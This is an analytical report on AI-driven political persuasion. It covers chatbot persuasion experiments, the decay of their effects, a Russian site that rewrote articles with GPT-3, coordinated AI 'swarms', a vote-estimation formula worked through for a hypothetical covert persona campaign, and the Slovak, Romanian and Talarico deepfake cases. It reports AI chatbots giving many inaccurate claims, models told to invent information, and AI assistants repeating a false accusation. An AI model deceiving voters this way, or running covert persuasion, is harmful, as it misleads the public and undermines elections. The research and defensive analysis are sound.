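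Chatting with a model moved opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model in one comparison and 52 percent more in another, which puts the effect of the single message at about seven points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two findings may be compatible, since a gap of about three points between formats is easy to miss without a very large sample. Most campaign posts are closer to the single message than to the chat, and people usually scroll past them quickly.

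The number of checkable factual claims the AI made was the best predictor of persuasion, accounting for about 44 percent of the variation between the experimental conditions. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the rate was 62 percent when it was instructed to argue with facts and 78 percent under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22 claims per conversation and about 30 percent were inaccurate, so a participant received six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

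The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. But participants were poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims a person heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the partner had lied.

The explanation based on facts is still disputed. Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same kind of instruction and found no overall gain: Claude and Grok became more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. The accuracy problem may also be uneven across the political spectrum. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) emphasises that, in the experiments on candidates, the chatbots' facts were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions.

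### How long the effect lasts

| Experiment | Measure | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Share supporting the tuition policy | Five weeks | About 40 percent |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Average of three immigration questions | Five weeks | 57 percent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Agreement with UK policies | One month | 36 to 42 percent |
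| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Agreement with UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 14 percent |

The first two rows describe the same people, so the share of the effect that lasts depends on whether researchers count converts or measure the average change. An estimate should use the same measure for an effect's size and its decay.

The last row comes from a September 2026 survey, the longest follow-up so far. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About two-thirds of the original participants answered, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for the dropouts. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

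Opinions seem to slip back quickly at first and then slowly. If an effect lost 60 percent every month, about 1 percent would remain after five months, far less than the 14 percent in the 2026 survey. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and questions, but it shows that the first month's loss can't be projected forward as a straight line or a constant monthly rate. By these figures, a conversation in the final week before an election keeps most of its effect until polling day, while one held the previous winter keeps about a seventh.

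### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer in a survey without acting on it, so researchers have also measured behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a neutral chat.

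The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight conditions of the second. With so few conditions, these estimates are imprecise, and the first is still consistent with a true correlation of about 0.5. But opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters appear to be separate effects, and a campaign could affect turnout without changing anyone's mind.

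None of these experiments recorded votes, and signing a petition a few minutes after a conversation is much easier than voting weeks later. In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, the AI also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. When the same people received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

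### A propaganda site that adopted AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real campaign instead of a chatbot built for research. DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian operation, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 20, 2023, it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. After that date, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The site's operators accidentally revealed this by publishing notes that the model had added to its text.

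The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier period and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

This is good evidence that AI let the operators publish more without losing quality. It is weaker evidence about influence, because people in the survey experiment read articles that researchers gave them. The site also began drawing on different sources when it adopted AI, so the comparison mixes the effects of the tool and the new material. Most of the rewritten articles were probably filler meant to make the site look genuine. The site's most successful falsehood, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress. More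 filler may have helped such a story look credible, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Who would agree to talk

In the 2026 experiments on UK policies, participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Chen and colleagues tested persuasion outside a survey by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Even when they offered a dollar for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (under 1 percent) wrote two or more messages. Judging by the transcripts, people who came through Meta also seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than the paid volunteers. The effect measured in surveys may therefore overstate the effect even on the few who respond to such an advertisement.

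An influence campaign can start a conversation by having an account reply to someone's post. That person doesn't need to click on an advertisement, but still has to answer and keep reading.

People's attitudes to AI outreach may matter too. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The study randomly varied whether the campaign used a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade. People judged the AI version less acceptable, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 0.55 in the UK. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and expected to avoid later contact from it. But they were just as willing to talk to the AI as to a human.

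That last result is a reason to doubt that dislike of AI alone will protect voters. The experiment measured reactions to a written description, and no participant talked to a chatbot. A covert campaign would also avoid the penalty as long as people thought its accounts were human.

### Replies, distrust and repeated contact

Voters in a campaign hear from both sides, but most of these experiments have one persuader and no opponent. The second 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of what opposition might do, because each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. GPT-5 moved 20.9 percent of opponents to support a policy and 11.9 percent of supporters to oppose it. If half the electorate started on each side and everyone talked to a chatbot from the other side, the policy would gain about 4.5 points, a smaller shift than either chatbot would cause alone. This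 assumes that both sides reach everybody. A covert campaign would face less resistance among people the other side ignores.

People's trust in the speaker also varies more in real life than in a survey. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, chatbots are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased. The effect of a campaign account might therefore drop sharply once someone identifies it as foreign or partisan. Most study participants have no such reason for suspicion, since researchers have approved the conversation and a known company hosts it. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that messages from friends can be unusually effective. Their results may therefore understate the effect of a persona that has spent months in an online group.

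Nobody has measured how months of contact with the same AI persona change people's views. Suppose each conversation moves a person ten points and 60 percent of the total effect fades within a month. With one conversation a month, the effect would build up to about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next, so an experiment with a single conversation would understate the effect of repeated contact. But later conversations may be less persuasive than the first, because the person has already heard the arguments or grown tired of the subject.

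### Many accounts that feign agreement

A participant in a chatbot experiment talks to a single chatbot, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) worry about many AI agents working together. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in 2026, describes a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal with little human supervision and adapt to how people respond. They see the main danger as synthetic consensus, in which thousands of seemingly independent accounts in different communities express the same view, and people adjust their own opinions to what they think others believe.

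How much confidence a reader should take from many endorsements depends on whether they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary person is right about some claim 60 percent of the time. If one person endorses it, an undecided reader should become 60 percent confident. If ten people endorse it after thinking separately, the odds multiply by 1.5 ten times and the reader's confidence should rise to about 98 percent. If one operator wrote all ten endorsements, together they deserve no more weight than one, and none at all if the operator would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true. A reader who mistakes the accounts for ten people will be far too confident.

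Real people don't calculate like this, and many discount what strangers say online, so the example shows the direction of the error but not its size. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which people and AI agents exchanged messages in pairs over 40 rounds to work towards a shared description. People were less willing to adopt the wording of a partner they took for an AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. Agreeing on a description is very different from choosing a candidate, so the result may not carry over to elections.

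Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and engagement. They list trends that could limit the harms, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. Platforms also have a commercial reason to act if users start to leave.

Their use of the Russian case is less convincing. They cite the finding that 1 percent of users received 70 percent of the Internet Research Agency's tweets as an example of the limits of human-run campaigns, which AI could help overcome. But that concentration came largely from which accounts people chose to follow, and cheaper writing doesn't change those choices. A swarm would have to reach communities that the earlier trolls rarely did, and persuasion experiments don't test whether it can.

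Testing the effect of a swarm of artificial accounts would take a different design because members of a community influence one another. Researchers would have to randomly assign whole communities to have the accounts or not, then compare the averages. If opinions within each group move together, a trial with 20,000 people in 40 online groups has an effective sample size closer to 40 than to 20,000. Researchers would also have to either deceive people who had not agreed to take part or tell them in advance, which would weaken the illusion the trial is meant to test.

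## Estimating how many votes an AI-driven campaign could move

The persuasion experiments measure what a message does to one person who agreed to receive it. To estimate votes in an election, an analyst multiplies that effect by the number of people the campaign reaches, and then by several fractions that allow for the difference between an experiment and ordinary life:

votes moved = R × E × S × D × L × V − C

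R is the number of people the campaign reaches, and E is the share of them who engage, which for a chatbot means having a conversation with it. S is the effect measured in a survey experiment, written as a fraction, so four percentage points is 0.04. D is the survey-to-field discount, the fraction of S that remains outside the experiment, where people aren't paid to concentrate. L is the share of the effect left on election day, V is the share of the affected people who vote, and C is the number of votes that counter-messages win back.

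The word "discount" can mislead, because D is the share of the effect that remains. A discount of 1 percent therefore reduces the effect much more than a discount of 14 percent.

It is easy to count the same loss twice. If researchers averaged an effect over everyone on a mailing list, including people who ignored the message, their result already accounts for E. C covers only the responses the campaign provokes, such as fact-checks or a rival's rebuttals. The rival's ordinary advertising would have run anyway, so it is part of the counterfactual.

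### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues (2025) used a shorter version of this formula, without V and C, to compare the cost of persuading people by chatbot and by video. For video, they assumed a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. According to Google, these ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, but campaign professionals said they had paid about $50 during the 2024 election. Chen and colleagues used the higher price, or five cents per view. In their survey experiment, the video still raised support for lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants by five points about a month later. They assumed that 1 percent of this effect would carry over to a real campaign. That leaves 0.05 points, or one new supporter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

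For the chatbot, they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to it. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Running the model added about five cents per conversation, bringing the cost of each conversation to $3.68. Here the researchers assumed the full five-point effect, or one new supporter for every 20 conversations, so each new supporter would cost $74. They also tried an advertisement that offered a dollar for a conversation, and they priced conversations with volunteers from Prolific, the survey platform they had used for their experiments.

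This table gives their estimates, and then the same estimates with a 14 percent discount applied to every method.

| Method | Cost of one view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, as published | Cost with a 14 percent discount for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, $1 reward, through a Meta advertisement | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
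| Chatbot, Prolific volunteers | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The ranking reverses because Chen and colleagues discounted the video's effect by 99 percent and did not discount the chatbot's. They based the remaining 1 percent on a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals. The researchers told them that a video had moved opinion by 16 points in an experiment and asked how much of this effect would remain one day after people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

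Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident when they predict what will persuade people. These are good reasons to distrust the 14 percent, but they apply to chatbots too. The chatbot estimate is partly defensible because someone who answers an advertisement and types a reply is already paying attention, whereas a YouTube viewer can look away. But the people who came through Meta seemed less persuadable than the paid volunteers, so the chatbot's effect should be discounted too.

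The comparison depends heavily on how much of the video's effect is assumed to survive. An unpaid chatbot conversation costs about 74 times as much as a video view. If the two are equally persuasive, the chatbot is cheaper per persuaded voter only when less than about 1.4 percent of the video's effect survives, even if all of the chatbot's does. For Prolific volunteers, the threshold is about 2.1 percent. Using Google's prices would also reverse the ranking, because the video would then cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1 percent of its effect survived.

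More persuasive models don't change this estimate much. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots had 1.5 to 2.3 times the effect of a video or an advertisement. Doubling the chatbot's effect would reduce the $526 figure to $263.

The researchers' broader conclusion was that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than ordinary campaigning. Discounting the chatbot and video effects equally strengthens that conclusion. Their comparison favoured the chatbot, yet they still found that it could not reach many people. They estimated that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Even that may be too many, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. Reaching all 110,000 or so American users of Prolific would yield 5,500 votes. A month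 of video advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. If both effects were discounted to 14 percent of their full size, the video would win about 294,000 votes and the chatbot advertised on Meta about 8,000.

"Votes" is a generous word here, since these are new supporters of one tuition policy.

Recruiting the person accounted for all but five cents of the $3.68 cost of a chatbot conversation. A covert campaign could avoid paying for advertisements by using fake accounts to reply to strangers' posts. If the remaining five cents were the only cost, the chatbot would be as cheap as the video. But the operator must also create accounts and replace the ones that platforms suspend, and there is no good public figure for how many strangers would keep talking.

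### Checking the discount against real advertising

A field trial can show whether 1 percent or 14 percent is closer to the truth. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues) analyses the trial that removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Because people mostly saw advertisements from their own party, the researchers could estimate the effect of each party's spending. Their 95 percent confidence interval rules out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000, which is equivalent to a cost below about $33 per net vote.

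They count a person who switches sides as two net votes, so the limit is 15 switchers per $1,000. At their average price of $25.10 per 1,000 appearances, $1,000 bought about 40,000 appearances. Each appearance therefore shifted support by at most about 0.04 percentage points among the people who saw it. Discounting a five-point survey effect to 14 percent of its size gives 0.7 points per view, nearly 19 times this limit. Discounting it to 1 percent gives 0.05 points, slightly above the limit.

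This suggests that 1 percent is a reasonable discount for presidential votes, though the comparison is loose. Facebook users can scroll past an advertisement, while YouTube viewers had to sit through theirs. Nearly half of the presidential advertisements in the trial asked for donations, and only about a quarter tried to persuade. Voters also hold firmer opinions about a president than about tuition fees, so a larger share of the effect may remain in a referendum on an unfamiliar question.

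The trial is also consistent with advertising being reasonably cost-effective. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of $170 per vote for television advertising, or about six votes per $1,000, which is well inside their interval.

### A covert campaign in an invented state

Suppose a state has 4 million adults, 3 million of whom vote in a race between two candidates. A foreign agency runs AI personas that start conversations with people online and argue for one candidate. The winning margin is 0.77 points, the same as Trump's in Wisconsin in 2016. That is 23,100 votes, so the campaign would have had to persuade 11,550 people to switch sides to erase the gap.

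The values for reach come from 2016. Russian tweets appeared in the timelines of about 13 percent of American adults, and Facebook estimated that Russian posts on its platform reached about half of adults. The low value, 1 percent, is closer to the small audiences of most AI campaigns that OpenAI has exposed.

Open campaigns provide the best evidence on engagement. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes an AI assistant that texted more than 1.1 million voters in support of Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate. Just over 10,000 people replied, about 0.9 percent. Taylor won easily, but nobody measured whether the texts had helped. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, quotes Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells such texting. He puts the reply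 rate at 5 to 10 percent, and says 10 to 20 percent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, which means 0.5 to 2 percent of those texted have a long conversation. His firm has sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. This may be lower than the reply rate he gives because the firm texts some people more than once. The unpaid Meta advertisement did worse, at 0.4 percent.

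The survey effect should be one measured on support for candidates, since this is an election between two people. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. The low value is half that shift, because these are points on a rating scale, not votes. The high value is the ten-point shift on policies that Hackenburg and colleagues measured when they limited the AI to human message length and speed.

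The low value for the share of the effect left on election day comes from the follow-up surveys after five to ten months, and the middle value comes from the follow-up after one month. The high value assumes a chat in the final days before the election. In the table, C is the share of the gain that survives counter-messages. Its low value comes from the 2026 case in which chatbots argued for both sides, which shrank one side's gain to about 43 percent of its original size. The middle value of C and all three turnout values are assumptions.

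| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 40,000 | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Share who have a conversation | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| Effect in a survey experiment | 2 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| Survey-to-field discount | 1% | 14% | 60% |
| Share of the effect left on election day | 14% | 40% | 90% |
| Share who vote | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Share left after counter-messages | 40% | 80% | 100% |
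| **People who switch** | **fewer than 1** | **about 7** | **about 1,900** |
| **Change in the margin** | **0** | **less than 0.001 points** | **0.13 points** |

Even with every term at its high value, the campaign closes about a sixth of the gap. To close all of it, about 12 percent of the 2 million people reached, or roughly 240,000, would have to talk to a persona. In the middle case, 5,000 people do. If every one of them voted and switched sides, the margin would change by 10,000 votes, less than half of what the campaign needs.

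The effect per conversation provides a second check. In the middle case, a conversation shifts the election-day vote of the people who have one by an average of 0.22 points (4 × 0.14 × 0.4). Kalla and Broockman's pooled field experiments gave an average of 0.13 points, with an interval that reached 0.55, so the middle value falls within that interval. The high value is 5.4 points, about ten times the top of the interval, which makes it very unlikely in a general election, though more plausible in a referendum.

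### People who read but never reply

The table leaves out everyone who sees a persona's posts without answering. They far outnumber the people who answer, so even a tiny effect on each of them could outweigh the effect of the conversations. The trial of Facebook advertising suggests a limit of about 0.75 net votes per 1,000 appearances. If the campaign's posts appeared ten times to each of 500,000 people, they would change the margin by at most about 3,800 votes, or 0.13 points. Closing a gap of 23,100 votes would take at least about 31 million appearances, nearly eight for every adult in the state.

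That limit is the top of a confidence interval that includes zero, not a best estimate. It also comes from labelled advertisements, which might persuade less than posts that seem to come from a neighbour, though posts from an account with no followers might persuade nobody.

A campaign could also change the result through turnout. Text messages raised turnout by 0.25 points in the 2018 US midterm elections, according to research reported by Northeastern Global News. If a campaign sent similar messages to 500,000 people who already favoured its candidate, it would gain about 1,250 votes, far more than the middle estimate for conversations. Gaining 23,100 votes this way would take more than 9 million recipients, over twice the state's adult population. A hostile campaign might also try to keep the other side's supporters at home, but no comparably reliable figure exists for the effect of doing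 so.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The low and high cases in the table differ by a factor of about two million, mostly because both cases require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. A more realistic range is based on two assumptions: that each term's true value falls between its low and high values nine times in ten, and that errors in different terms are unrelated. Because the terms multiply, the calculation uses the logarithm of each term's high value divided by its low value. The combined spread is the square root of the sum of the squares of these logarithms. The true number of switchers would then lie within a factor of about 25 of the middle estimate, or between zero and about 170.

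In the same calculation, the discount accounts for about 40 percent of the total, reach for about 37 percent, and the survey effect for only 6 percent. Yet most researchers studying AI persuasion try to measure the survey effect more precisely. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the number of people who see digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does.

For any one campaign, platform records or the operator's chat logs could remove most of the uncertainty about reach and engagement. The discount would then account for about 70 percent of the uncertainty that remains. A trial with open campaigns could measure the discount, because firms such as Santalucia's already have thousands of conversations with voters.

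If only 1 percent of people reply to a campaign's texts, the placebo method from the canvassing experiments would work much better than texting a random half of a list and comparing how the two halves vote. The firm would wait for people to reply, then randomly give them either a persuasive conversation or a neutral one about polling places and hours. With the Wisconsin campaign's 10,000 repliers split in two, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 2.8 points. But with the middle values in the table, the effect just after a conversation would be 0.56 points (4 × 0.14). Detecting that would take 125,000 people in each group, or about 24,000 in each if an earlier question about voting intentions predicted the vote very well. Two firms with 25,000 conversations each could together roughly reach the smaller number if nearly everyone also answered a survey. The trial would measure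 the discount for an openly labelled AI, which might differ from the discount for a covert persona.

### Simulated campaigns

Some researchers study covert campaigns without exposing real voters to them by simulating both the operators and the public. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network in which language models play both ordinary users and the operators, who use fake accounts. A manager program gives the operators private instructions. The campaign goes through ten phases, from studying the audience to spreading the message and revising the plan.

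Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude, such as trust in Russia. When a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates how persuasive the post is, which direction it pushes and how confident the model is in that reading. The program multiplies these ratings by several preset numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source, a weight for repeated posts and an update rate for the attitude, to get the change in the civilian's score. Olejnik and colleagues ran each campaign alongside an otherwise identical simulation without operators. They call the difference in the civilians' average movement "directional lift".

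Their main tests used 13 pairs of runs with 10,000 civilians and, in the active runs, 1,000 operators. One campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three results were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The researchers also completed a run with 100,000 civilians to show that the system works at that size.

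The simulated lift of 0.130 on a ten-point scale depends on how much a persuasive post changes a civilian's mind, which Olejnik and colleagues set themselves. Doubling that update rate would roughly double the lift, so it would be a mistake to read the result as a 1.3-point effect on real people. The simulation takes the survey effect and the discount in the estimation formula as inputs, so it can't provide evidence about either.

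The small p-values come from comparing repeated runs of the same program, so they show only that the lift is larger than the random variation between runs. Adding civilians makes the average steadier, but they are no more like voters. The system also relies on a language model's ratings of persuasiveness, and even human ratings are a poor guide to actual persuasion.

The simulated campaign also has far more contact with its audience than real campaigns seem to have. It has one operator for every ten civilians, which would mean 400,000 fake accounts in the invented state. About half of the civilians had some recorded interaction involving an operator, while about 1 percent of voters answered AI texts in real campaigns.

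Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion and that any such claim would need calibration against real observations. They present the system as a tool for making assumptions explicit and practising defence. For instance, it can show how a message's spread changes when a platform alters its feed, or whether investigators can spot operators who write in different styles.

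Researchers could test a simulation by checking whether it predicts known field results. They could load it with the political advertisements that Facebook users saw in autumn 2020 and, without adjusting the update rate to fit, check whether removing them changes almost nothing. The simulation should also predict a large gain for pro-Russian parties in the parts of Ukraine that could receive Russian television. Getting both results right would give some reason to trust its estimate of D.

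## Judging claims that a campaign swung an election: Slovakia, Romania and the United States

Claims about real elections usually start from the result. A candidate does unexpectedly well or badly, investigators find fake accounts or a fake recording, and commentators treat the second fact as the cause of the first. Five questions help to test such a claim:

1. Who was behind the campaign, and how strong is the evidence?
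2. How many voters saw its material, and did they see it before they voted?
3. How many votes would have to change to give a different outcome?
4. What else was happening that could have moved the same votes?
5. What would the result have been without the campaign, and what does that estimate rest on?

The third question is the quickest to answer because election authorities publish the counts. The answer still depends on whether "outcome" means first place, a place in a run-off or a majority in parliament, since each needs a different number of votes.

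### Slovakia's fake recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on September 30, 2023, a recording began to spread on Telegram and Facebook. In it, voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and a well-known journalist discussed how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denied the conversation took place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that the recording was made with AI. Slovak law imposes a campaign silence in the last 48 hours, which made the recording harder to rebut. Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9 percent, and Progressive Slovakia finished second with 18.0 percent. Some commentators abroad called the vote the first election swung by a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person's voice or face.

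In the year after the election, nobody publicly established who had made the recording. Around the time it appeared, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of meddling on Šimečka's behalf. The accusation suggests Russia had a motive, but it is weak evidence that Russia made the recording. Nobody published a reliable count of how many people heard it.

Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 148,000 votes out of just under 3 million. For the recording to have decided first place by switching votes, about 74,000 people would have had to move from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Suppose a tenth of voters heard it and were typical of the electorate. Only about 61,000 of them would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia, so the recording could not have decided first place even if all of them had switched to Smer. If half of all voters heard it, about a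 quarter of the Progressive Slovakia supporters among them would have had to switch to Smer within two days. Some may have stayed at home instead, but each of them would have changed the margin by one vote rather than two.

Two exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia narrowly first, and people sometimes cite them as a sign that something changed the result. But exit polls question people who have just voted, so anyone the recording influenced had already acted on it. The gap between those polls and the count is a polling error and has no bearing on the recording. Polls in the last weeks of the campaign had Progressive Slovakia and Smer close together, mostly with Smer slightly ahead.

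A much smaller effect could have changed the government, though. One of Fico's two coalition partners, the Slovak National Party, cleared the 5 percent threshold for entering parliament by only about 18,000 votes. Without it, his coalition would have fallen short of a majority. The recording didn't mention that party, and nobody has shown that the recording won it any votes. Still, the party's narrow entry into parliament is a better basis for arguing that the recording mattered than the race for first place.

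Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, question the claim that the recording swung the vote. They argue that many Slovaks were already receptive to pro-Russian messages, partly because they had little trust in institutions and some politicians spread such messages themselves. This argument doesn't measure the recording's effect, and a distrustful public might be easier to fool. But the people most ready to believe that liberals were rigging the election probably weren't going to vote for them anyway. Russian television in Ukraine similarly had the most effect on viewers who were already pro-Russian.

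### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, a court cancelled a national election because of such a claim. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had praised Vladimir Putin and criticised NATO, had about 5 percent or less in most polls a few weeks before the presidential election. He campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no spending. On November 24, 2024, he won the first round with 22.9 percent.

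The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on December 2. On December 4 the president released summaries of intelligence about the online campaign, and on December 6 the court annulled the whole election, two days before the run-off and after Romanians abroad had begun to vote. The court cited undeclared funding and the use of digital technology and AI in ways that were hidden from voters and broke electoral law.

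The released summaries described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote, and a Romanian who had given roughly $381,000 in one month to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. Marketing firms had paid influencers to post videos about the ideal president without labelling them as political. The Romanian agencies compared these methods with Russian operations in neighbouring countries but published no proof that Russia had paid for them.

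Snoop, a Romanian investigative site, later reported that the tax authority had traced the money for one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. The videos named nobody, and commenters filled in Georgescu's name. The party denied that it had meant to help him. TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, according to documents that the US House Judiciary Committee published in 2026. The evidence that somebody paid for hidden promotion is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one operator, Russian or otherwise, ran the whole effort.

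None of these findings measures an effect on votes. Georgescu would have missed the run-off only if he had finished behind both Elena Lasconi, who came second, and Marcel Ciolacu, who came third, 2,740 votes behind her. He would have had to lose about 233,000 votes, or one in nine, if those voters had split almost evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu. If they had stayed at home, he would have had to lose about 351,000, or one in six.

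That is far more than field trials of American campaigning would suggest, but those trials are a poor guide to Romania. Kalla and Broockman's average effect of nearly zero comes from contests between two familiar parties. Romania's first round had more than a dozen candidates, several of whom competed for the same nationalist voters, so people could switch to Georgescu without changing sides. In October the court had also barred another far-right candidate, which left her supporters looking for someone else. To estimate the campaign's effect, we would need to know how many people would have found Georgescu if he had made the same videos without the paid promotion and fake accounts, and nobody knows that.

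The rerun gives a rough indication of the operation's effect. In March 2025 the authorities barred Georgescu from standing again, and on May 4 George Simion, a nationalist party leader who had his support, won the first round with 41.0 percent. In November 2024 he and Georgescu had together won 36.8 percent. Nationalist support held up without the 2024 TikTok operation, so the operation may mainly have affected which nationalist people chose. The comparison is imperfect because the annulment angered many voters, and some of Simion's support was probably a protest against it. He lost the run-off on May 18 to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4 percent to 53.6.

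In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plan to provoke unrest after the annulment, and the prosecutor general described a Russian disinformation effort before the vote. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. The alleged plan dates from after the first round, so even a conviction would not show what influenced voters in that round.

### How much proof an annulment needs

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published an urgent report in January 2025 on when a court may annul an election. The commission did not rule on the facts of the Romanian case. In its view, a court should annul an election only in very exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, when irregularities were so serious that they may have influenced the outcome. The commission said the court must establish the facts clearly, give its reasons and let the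 affected parties present their own evidence. It must not rely solely on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. The commission accepted that an illegal online campaign, including one financed from abroad, could be a ground for annulment, but warned that such violations are particularly hard to prove.

"May have influenced" requires only that a decisive effect be plausible, which is a much lower bar than a measured effect on votes. In a close race, almost any campaign would meet it, because no study can rule out an effect of a few hundredths of a point. The other conditions, which concern proof that someone broke the law, therefore have to protect against careless annulments. A court can use bank records to prove a hidden payment, even though it could not determine how many votes the payment moved.

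By these standards the Romanian decision looks weak. The court acted on its own initiative, two days after the release of summaries. The public could not examine the evidence behind them. The hidden funding might have justified the same decision if investigators had first documented it properly, but the run-off was two days away and they had no time. A court in that position has to choose between annulling on thin evidence and letting a possibly tainted vote go ahead.

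### The video about James Talarico

The false video about Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appeared on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began. A man in it claimed to be a former pupil whom Talarico had sexually assaulted. In a phone interview reported in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), the real former pupil whose name the video used said that he was not the man in it and that Talarico had never done anything of the kind. A detection tool rated the two clips more than 99 percent likely to be AI-made.

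Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, a partisan newsletter, reports that the next day Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516 with high confidence. Storm-1516 had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate, in 2024. The video was part of a wider effort. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

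The figures for its audience are less certain. The Council on Foreign Relations reports more than 850,000 views in the first day, before X suspended the account. Koithan (2026), in *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign*, cites a New York Times figure of close to a million views for the group's deepfakes of him. On election day Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, gave more than 1.3 million. All three figures count views rather than Texas voters, and they leave out people who saw the claim in Gemini, Copilot or Google's AI Overview, all of which repeated it.

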